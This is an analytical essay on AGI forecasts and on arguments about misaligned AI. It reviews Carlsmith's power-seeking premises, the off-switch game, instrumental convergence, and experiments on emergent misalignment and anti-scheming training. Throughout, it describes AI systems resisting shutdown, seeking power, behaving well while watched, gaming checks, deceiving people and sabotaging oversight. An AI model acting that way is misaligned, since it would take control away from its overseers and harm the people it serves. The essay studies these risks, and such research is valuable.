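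The gap in the models' ability is probably smaller than 33-fold. METR times skilled people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's staff know their own code, and Naam accepts that an expert doing familiar work can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. If they delegate harder tasks every month, the success rate will rise more slowly than the models' ability. Even so, these tasks make up an AI researcher's job, and the models still fail most of the longer ones. Failure rates this high are compatible with AGI in a few years, but they make it hard to believe that AGI is a few months away.

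Cost is another obstacle. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The task came from a public contest in which volunteers had already made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models were better value than people only up to a certain budget, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for human work, $3,300 buys 22 hours. Two of the six models made real improvements, of about 1% and 1.5%. METR did not test the newest models, and it used only one contest, which people had already worked on extensively.

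### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The shortest forecasts rely on AI improving AI, the feedback that Good described in 1965. On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. It looked at Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

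By Naam's rule of thumb, five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The best score has lately risen by about 14 points a year, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months. At twice that pace, the horizon would double about every two months, and the dates in the table would be earlier. Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems may be less than a year away from improving themselves without human help.

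Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which a co-founder called proprietary. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it relies on Anthropic for access. It disclosed that one of the report's authors received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. An earlier METR trial gives good reason not to rely on that number, because programmers in it thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

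OpenAI published fuller data two weeks later and found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure. Naam adds that Anthropic's acceleration came partly from catching up with the leaders, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one said that an agent had suggested important ones. AI can help a company a lot without starting an explosion, which in the economic models depends on whether each round of improvement is larger than the last. A single doubling of pace at one company does not show whether that is happening.

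The developers' own dates should be discounted somewhat, because the developers have a commercial interest in them. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, argues that talk of imminent AGI, even as a source of doom, helps such companies raise enormous sums. But the developers have also used models that nobody else has seen. The acceleration METR reported at Anthropic is clearest in unreleased models, so people who judge only from public ones may be several months behind.

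### What experts and the public expect

Surveys of experts give much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports on a panel questioned in April and May. The median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The panel used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

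These dates are also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the chance would reach 50% only some years after 2050. However, the institute has acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The survey also came before the autumn's evidence of acceleration.

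In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in AI, gave a median date of 2042. Its earlier surveys show how much the wording of the question matters. In 2023, it asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every occupation, and the median was 2116. The 69-year gap is inconsistent because occupations are made of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation.

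Perhaps "task" makes people think of something like translating a page, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or teacher and everything she does, including work she wouldn't call a task. If so, the later date for occupations takes account of work that the earlier date for tasks overlooks. But people might also find it harder to imagine a whole profession gone. Researchers also give later dates when AI Impacts names a year and asks for a probability than when it does the reverse. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047. AI researchers are not necessarily good at forecasting AI, and their answers look more like impressions than calculations.

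In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults for Korinek and colleagues, asking when AI would do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level on six of them by 2030. The table gives the answers for four of the tasks.

| Task | AI can already do it | By 2030 | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine business emails and documents | 53% | 75% | 19% |
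| A working software product | 24% | 58% | 27% |
| Running a small online business with no employees | 19% | 52% | 32% |
| A Nobel-level scientific discovery | 12% | 39% | 40% |

On the hardest task, opinion is divided almost evenly between "by 2030" and "never", with only about a fifth of people choosing a date in between. The 19% who think AI will never write a routine email as well as a professional may hold professional emails to a high standard, or may not have tried using AI to write one. These answers are better evidence of what people are prepared for than of when AGI will arrive, and being able to do all eight tasks would still fall short of being able to do every human task.

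### Forecasts that move

Some forecasters update their dates continually. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027. By December the group had a new model, described in 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (2026). The model's central date was May 2031 for a system that writes software almost unaided, and July 2034 for one far beyond human intelligence. The main change was that it now accounted for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips.

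Sceptics took this as an admission. Marcus wrote that the United States had built its national policy around a fantasy. Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* reported a more specific reason for later dates from Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report. He thought AI would need many more practical skills for messy real conditions before a scenario like *AI 2027* could happen, and that real-world inertia would slow any complete change in society. In November 2026, however, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying that the intelligence explosion "will be happening in 2027 after all".

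Over 19 months, his forecast moved about four years later and then most of the way back. These revisions were reasonable, since a good deal of new evidence had arrived. But if a year of news can move a forecast by four years in either direction, its margin of error must have been at least four years, even though the model gave a specific month.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit predictions, have also moved in both directions. In 2020 the median date for the first general AI system was roughly fifty years away. By the end of 2024 it was 2031, but by July 2026 it had moved later, to October 2032, despite a year and a half of rapid progress. The median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028.

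The two Metaculus dates differ by four years largely because their conditions differ. The weak version has to pass tests that include exam questions and an old Atari game. The stronger version also has to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, which requires a robot. Neither set of conditions covers all human tasks, so a system could pass the tests and still be unable to run a nursery. A system that could run most offices might also fail the stronger version's tests because it couldn't assemble the car.

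### What interest rates might reveal

In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania observes that people who regard AI as a normal technology look at market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. Share prices are not much help in judging how far away AGI is, because an AI company can be very profitable without building it. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* that inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates are a better guide.

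Their reasoning is that people save less if they expect to be much richer later, because extra money will then matter less to them. They also save less if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more, so real interest rates should rise whether people expect abundance or extinction. In the standard formula,

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *γg*,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth of consumption and *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, growth of 2% and *γ* equal to 1, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 15%, it would be 16%.

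In 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from low real interest rates that investors put a very low probability on transformative AI within ten years. They pointed out that anyone who disagreed could borrow cheaply and invest or spend the money, and that spending it would pay off even if the world ended. In 2025, American 30-year inflation-protected bonds yielded only about 2.5%.

The formula supports a somewhat weaker conclusion if investors are merely unsure about explosive growth. If they see a 10% chance that growth will jump to 15% in ten years and otherwise expect 2% for ever, the 30-year rate is 3.3%, barely above the ordinary 3%. At a 50% chance, it is 5.1%. A small chance of explosive growth raises the rate so little because savers hold bonds mainly for futures in which they will need the money, and a future of abundance is not one of them. Low rates are therefore good evidence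 that investors are not confident of explosive growth soon, but poor evidence that they consider it very unlikely.

Another difficulty is that *g* is the growth of savers' own consumption. In many of the models of full automation, output soars while wages collapse. A worker who expects that should save as much as possible beforehand, which would push rates down. Rates could therefore stay low even when AGI was clearly close, if enough people expected others to get the proceeds. Investors who disagree with the market also find it hard to bet against it for long. Banks do not lend large sums to people who expect the world to end and plan to spend the money before then, and an investor who correctly predicts AGI but bets on it five years too early may lose everything before it arrives.

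In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple version of the theory, this means that investors lowered their expectations of growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. Yields could also have fallen because savers had begun to worry about their jobs, and yields alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

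## Why a capable system might not serve human interests

The usual argument that AGI could endanger people assumes that the system would pursue a goal that differs from what people want, and that power over people would help it succeed. The system would not have to hate them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks this argument into six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as true. Carlsmith wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on risks from AI.

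1. By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for those plans, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, hacking and persuasion.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to use.
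4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Forecasts of AGI are relevant to the premise that such systems will be possible, although a system could meet Carlsmith's description and still be unable to fold laundry. The other premises depend on what people choose to build, what goals training produces, and how well the rest of the world can respond.

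### Whether anyone needs to build agents

One way to avoid the problem is to build tools that have no long-term goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as ones that translate, design engines or develop new services. Even very fast AI research would not require a single self-improving system, because people could automate the research with many specialised tools. A translation service could know an enormous amount about the world and have no aim beyond translating the next document.

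Drexler lists several risks that would remain. Cheap and powerful services could help people with bad intentions and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also thinks researchers need to do more work on how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Since 2019 the market has moved towards agents, which now account for most of the text in the records that Borri and colleagues analysed. Carlsmith had put the chance of strong incentives to build such systems at 80%, mainly because planning and understanding the situation seem useful for so many tasks. But most of today's agents fix a bug or write a report and then stop. They are closer to the services Drexler described than to a machine with plans for the next decade. AGI would be harder to keep within such limits. A system that replaced a company's manager would have to pursue aims for years, and an owner who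 wanted to save labour would not want to approve every step.

Some people doubt that AI systems have goals at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes an AI-written summary of their comments in which one expert attributes any harm to human values imprinted in the model. Carlsmith's argument requires only that systems make and carry out plans towards some objective, as a chess program does when it takes an undefended queen, even though it has no feelings about winning.

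### When the stated goal leaves something out

Suppose a system does pursue the goal people give it. People rarely manage to state everything they care about, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to the things they omit. In the model, a person values several features of the world that compete for limited resources. The system's goal mentions only some of these features, and the system keeps improving those for as long as it can.

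Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The table shows what could happen from one starting point if none of the four can fall below zero.

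| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 2 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 17.6 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The system ends with no diversity because, as long as any is left, it can give up a little and use the freed attention to earn more revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for any number of features, if the system reaches a final state, every feature its goal omits is at its minimum. In this example the designers gain at first, so a period of good results would not show that they had stated the goal correctly.

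How much this matters depends on how low the minimum is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that the final state may not be bad. For example, a website with no diversity is only dull. Their second theorem covers the case where gains in some features cannot keep making up for ever larger losses in others. The final state can then be arbitrarily bad, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. For a system that ran much of the world's industry, the omitted features might include clean air.

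Some remedies also follow from the model. People could revise the goal as conditions change, but only if the system allows it. The goal could also penalise changes to things it does not mention. A third option is to limit how hard the system optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several proposals of this kind. Stopping partway would have been ideal for the website, but its designers would have needed to know when to stop.

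Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this picture of goals is out of date. He discusses the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an older language model, it refused and replied that the point was to save lives. People may never need to give such a system a crude formula, because it already has a good grasp of what they mean.

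This is a strong objection to the older stories about machines that take instructions too literally, but a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Carlsmith notes that a program built to lose at chess doesn't start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) states the general claim, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis: almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. The thesis means only that an intelligent system can have bad goals. Learning from human writing might make decent goals much more likely, although a polite answer in conversation is weak evidence of how a system would act with real resources.

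Even perfect obedience might not be enough to make a system far more intelligent than people serve their interests. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who faithfully serve ants. If the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, they breed anteaters to kill. If they may take only actions that ants recognise, they cannot use a fungicide when disease strikes the colony. If they try to do what the ants would want if they understood physics, nobody can tell what that is. This problem is less serious for AGI that only matches human ability, because people could still understand most of its options.

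### When training instils a different goal

Developers usually train a modern AI system by rewarding good behaviour rather than by writing in a goal, so the system may learn any goal that would have produced the same behaviour. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. It also learned to value keys, and in places with plenty of them it collected keys and ignored the chests. The researchers had rewarded the right thing, but the training had not distinguished the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees quickly where they were plentiful, and then caused deforestation in other environments.

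Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems. Wider training makes such mistakes less likely, and any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. He also argues that a small error would not cause a catastrophe. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophic system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so highly that this harm hardly counted, and no known example comes close to either.

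Broader training seems likely to help in most situations. But developers cannot safely train a system in the situation that matters most, where it really could take power and nobody could stop it. They would have to simulate it, and a capable system might recognise the simulation. Punishing bad behaviour may not solve this either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that because seeking power often produces useful results, training could reward systems that do it discreetly.

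A misaligned system might also behave well on purpose until it was in use. Carlsmith considers this possible but thinks it requires quite specific conditions. The system would have to care about the long run, expect to gain from being used and escape detection by people looking for this behaviour. He estimates a 40% chance that alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems. The experiments suggest that some misalignment is likely but provide little evidence of how large it would be.

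### Why different goals could lead to the same behaviour

An instrumental goal is one worth pursuing because it helps achieve many other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 argued that intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals would pursue the same instrumental ones. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists the usual candidates, including self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even without a fear of death, it has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

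In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that supports this idea. Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or go through a door and stay forever in one of three rooms, and each of these four outcomes has a different reward. Across all the ways of assigning the rewards to the outcomes, the highest reward is in one of the rooms three-quarters of the time. With 99 rooms, it would be in one of them 99% of the time. In this sense, an agent does better under most goals by keeping its options open, and being switched off removes nearly all of them.

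Thorstad responds by replacing the single off state with a network of nine harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. When rewards are assigned at random, the highest reward is in that network three-quarters of the time, so the same reasoning predicts that most agents will go there and stay. If that prediction is right, there is an easy way to make AI safe. But if an intelligent agent would see that all nine states amount to being switched off, counting states is not a good way to predict its behaviour. Developers also do not choose goals by assigning rewards at random.

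Thorstad has a more basic objection that does not depend on the theorem. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Similarly, an agent that would find power useful won't necessarily pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity. This seems right, so the argument cannot rest on instrumental goals alone. But Thorstad got his scruples from being human and growing up among other people, whereas an AI system would have to get them from training. Whether it had them would depend on how well training instils goals.

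In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is an instrumental goal, but limited use in it for prediction, because one often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. A laboratory may be worth more than an army to one agent and less to another. The claim is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. If so, the behaviour of weak systems may be a poor guide to how very strong ones would behave.

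### Whether a system would let people switch it off

If people could always switch a misbehaving system off, most of these worries would be manageable. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a colleague asked when a machine would have a reason to let them. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. The robot aims to do what is good for the person but doesn't know exactly what that is.

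Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting a well-informed person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6

The robot does best by letting the person decide, because she stops the action only when it would harm her. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the off switch working. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting for her would have an expected value of −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

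A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason. If it knows the action is worth +10, the person can only agree or make a mistake. The table shows how the robot tolerates less human error as its confidence grows, assuming the person is as likely to approve a bad action as to stop a good one.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who is never wrong | Asking is best if the person's error rate is below |
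|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | never strictly better |

A confident machine is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a system that learned more about human preferences would become more confident, and it might come to treat adults much as the car treats the toddler. This would do little harm if the system was right about their preferences, but if it was confident and wrong, it would ignore their corrections when it most needed them.

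The game also assumes that the robot is trying to do what is good for the person. A robot with some other aim would learn nothing useful from her decision, however unsure it was about how to achieve that aim. Uncertainty can therefore keep a well-meaning system open to correction, but developers still have to build a system that is well-meaning. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) asks whether the difficulty of switching systems off strengthens the case for existential risk, and suggests that a clearer account of that difficulty may weaken some traditional arguments. A system that resisted being switched off in order to finish a routine task would be inconvenient, but not necessarily a threat to humanity.

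### Whether firms would buy systems that disobey

Firms have good reason to avoid AI systems that work against them. A misaligned accounting system loses its owner money, and the owner can sue the developer or buy from a competitor. Carlsmith also expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and liability, regulation and fear of a public backlash to make firms more cautious.

Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines part of this argument with an economic model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026). Each firm in the model owns some computing capacity, which an AI agent divides between useful work and an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for instance, might spend capacity on passing its performance tests instead of writing good software. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised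 task.

Market prices give an AI agent that partly values profit some reason to do useful work. If agents everywhere divert more capacity from useful work to raising their own scores, firms produce less and need fewer workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI services make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agent less reason to divert still more. An agent that gives only a little weight to its own score may divert nothing, even though its goals differ from its owner's.

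Shared risk weakens this discipline. Pinter assumes that total diversion by agents raises the chance of an event that destroys part of the economy's output. The event reduces profits but leaves the agents' scores unchanged, so useful work becomes worth less to them as the event becomes more likely. In one numerical example, the same technology and goals can lead agents to divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. Under Pinter's formula, the chance of the event is then roughly 14%, 83% or 99%, respectively. The middle outcome is unstable, and which of the other two occurs depends on what agents expect other agents to do.

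Pinter chose those numbers to show that several outcomes are possible. To gauge realistic values, he asked AI models for estimates. Their 12 central assessments imply that agents would divert 1% to 7% of capacity and that the event would have a 0.1% to 1.3% chance, with only one possible outcome in each case. Two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied gave chances of about 68% and 83%. None of these figures is a measurement, and Pinter acknowledges that the low diversion is largely an input to the exercise.

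The model does not really test whether firms would refuse to buy disobedient systems, because its firms cannot choose between AI suppliers. Pinter suggests studying that choice in later work, and it could impose more discipline on suppliers. But no single firm suffers all the harm from a risk that falls on everyone. A firm might reasonably accept a small chance of disaster for a large profit, and society might be much worse off if thousands of firms did the same. Customers also cannot punish a fault they haven't noticed. Market discipline is therefore a good reason to expect most AI products to do roughly what buyers want, but a weaker reason to expect protection against rare, shared or hidden failures.

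### Whether misbehaviour could grow into a loss of control

A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith expects serious failures to lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Nuclear accidents did much to slow reactor construction in some countries, and governments have so far kept human cloning off the market. He thinks corrections like these could well be enough if AI improves gradually. They would be less likely to work if it improved very quickly, or if safer systems were so much less capable that careful firms lost to careless ones.

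In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI. They expect it to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades, because organisations change slowly and are cautious about high-stakes uses. A system would have to perform reliably on minor decisions before anyone trusted it with major ones. They also distinguish a system's intelligence from its power, which depends on the access people give it. People can limit that access, monitor what the system does and build in ways to stop it, as engineers already do with software they don't fully trust. In their view, safety therefore doesn't depend on getting the system's goals exactly right.

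Much of this seems correct for hospitals, banks and power stations. It is less reassuring about AI companies, which use their most capable models internally before anyone else has them and have strong reasons to give them wide access. A record of good behaviour on minor decisions is also weaker evidence if the system can tell it is being tested. As Carlsmith points out, a misaligned system with long-term goals might behave well for years, because seizing power early would risk detection. Narayanan and Kapoor's view therefore depends on institutions keeping their controls even after a long run of success makes them look like a waste of money.

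Another objection is that conflict is risky, so a misaligned system might prefer to cooperate. Suppose a system can get 30% of the world's resources by trading with people. If it fights, it will get 90% if it wins and nothing if it loses. A system that values every unit equally should fight only if its chance of winning is above one in three. If extra resources matter less the more it has, it needs better odds. For example, if the value of resources rises with their square root, the chance has to be above 58%. Many systems with odd goals might therefore be good trading partners.

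By the same calculation, a system that will trade when it has a 5% chance of winning may stop once its chance reaches 60%, even if its goals haven't changed. People would also have less to offer. In Restrepo's model of a fully automated economy, a person's work is worth only the compute it frees, and a system that controlled most of the compute might not need it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* mentions a possible exception, in which an agent changes its own goals to always honour contracts so that others will trust it. That helps only if people can verify the change. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to rely on incentives to cooperate once AI systems are much more powerful than people.

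Not everyone agrees that losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, since the systems might create something valuable. Carlsmith accepts that humanity might one day rightly choose to share power with them, but he sees a 95% chance that an unintended and permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. Intelligent systems don't seem certain to develop good goals, and people would have had no say in it.

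### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems | 40% | 21% |
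| Unintended power-seeking causes over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate of the risk of disaster to more than 10%. Most of the doubt concerns alignment and control. Even if AGI and the incentives to build it were certain, the risk would be only about 10% using his other original numbers. Evidence that AGI is close therefore can't by itself make disaster likely on his estimate, although a faster arrival might leave less time to solve the alignment problem.

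Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make a risk look too small. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that an argument has three steps, each with a 10% chance of being true if alignment is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Each step on its own has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the first step is true, alignment is probably hard, and the later steps become much more likely. The correct probability that all three are true is 36.5%. Carlsmith's probabilities are supposed to allow for this, but he warns that people struggle to imagine fully what they would believe if the earlier steps had come true.

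Long arguments bias the estimate downward in other ways too. People are reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps tends to lower the result. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false, so the product of the premises' probabilities is a lower bound on the risk. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for this.

Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can also make a risk look too large. If people give one step a 10% chance because they are reluctant to go lower, and its true chance is 2%, the product will be five times too high. In a short argument, one plausible sentence can contain several doubtful steps that are easy to miss. Carlsmith adds that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it, and that detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong.

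He tried several other versions of the argument, including one with three premises, and made them all agree on about 5%. He admits this is weak confirmation, because he already knew his original answer. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for measuring the risk.

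### The case for near-certain disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has studied alignment since the early 2000s, think Carlsmith's numbers are far too low. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a machine far more intelligent than people, built with anything like present methods, would almost certainly kill everyone. They think most of the remaining uncertainty is about whether anyone will build one, and they call for an international agreement to prevent this.

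Yudkowsky and Soares begin with the point that developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the behaviour looks right, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. The result was a species that likes sweet food, invented calorie-free sweeteners and uses contraception. People understand what evolution selected them for, but they don't care. A superintelligent system might similarly understand what its developers wanted and pursue something else that had merely coincided with it during training.

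Their strongest argument is that engineers make most technology safe by watching it fail and then fixing it, but if a system capable enough to defeat humanity turns out to be misaligned, nobody will be left to fix it. Developers can test weaker systems first, but because those systems could not have defeated humanity, a method could work on all of them and still fail on the first one that can. Wiener had made a similar point about machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene.

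The comparison with evolution has limits. Unlike evolution, developers can aim for a particular result, examine the system they are training and adjust their methods when its behaviour departs from what it was trained for, as human behaviour did with contraceptives. They cannot yet do these things very well. The claim that there will be only one chance depends on how AI develops. If ability grows gradually and many different systems monitor one another, there may be several serious failures that people can learn from. If AI research speeds up sharply, there may be few or none.

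To be 95% sure of Carlsmith's last four premises together, one would also need to be nearly 99% sure of each, on average. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that a single fact makes all four likely, namely that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system the right goals. But for the argument to work, such a system would have to care so little about people that it would kill them for a modest gain. The usual reason for expecting this is that most possible goals give human survival no weight. This is another counting argument, and training on human language and human approval does not select goals at random from all possible goals.

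## How current AI systems behave in tests and in use

Researchers can test how training shapes existing AI systems, although nobody can test the goals of a superintelligent one. They can train a model on something narrow and see what else changes, or put AI agents in situations where breaking the rules would give them an advantage. Since the summer of 2026, they have also been able to study cases in which agents broke the rules without anyone planning it.

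### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o model on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. In each subject they trained some copies of GPT-4o on correct answers, some on obviously wrong ones and some on subtly wrong ones, then asked each copy 44 general questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects produced broad misalignment,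 while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Of the 2.1 million features, the one that most strongly controlled the misalignment was a feature they named the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the retrained copies. A plausible explanation is that the model's original training text included many villains, and that training it to give bad advice makes it act like the kind of character who would give it. Some reasoning models given similar training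 wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

Later experiments have repeated the effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models narrowly trained on medicine, finance or sport were each asked 168 questions from outside that training, eight times per question. They gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the misalignment was broad but uneven. A model's internal response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, which fits the idea that the training brings out something the model already contains.

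These results count against the hope that small errors in training lead only to small errors in behaviour. Thorstad's example of a harmless error was a system that cares slightly too much about green tea, but in these experiments a fault in one subject spread to many others. However, the researchers had to train the models on a great deal of deliberately bad material. When Wang and colleagues used text that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the retrained model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. The effect was also easy to reverse. In a model trained on insecure code, 200 good examples, about a thirtieth of the number that had caused the misalignment, removed it completely.

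One less dramatic experiment is probably more relevant to how developers train AI. When models learned to cheat on real coding tasks, they deceived people and sabotaged oversight more, though they did not become outright malicious. A developer could easily teach a model to cheat without meaning to, by rewarding it whenever its program passes an automatic check.

### Training against deception

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, worked with OpenAI to reduce deception in two reasoning models by training them to consult written principles against it before acting. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, concerns covert actions, in which a model breaks a rule or withholds information and hides having done so. In tests unlike the training, OpenAI's o3 took covert actions 13% of the time before the training and 0.4%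 afterwards.

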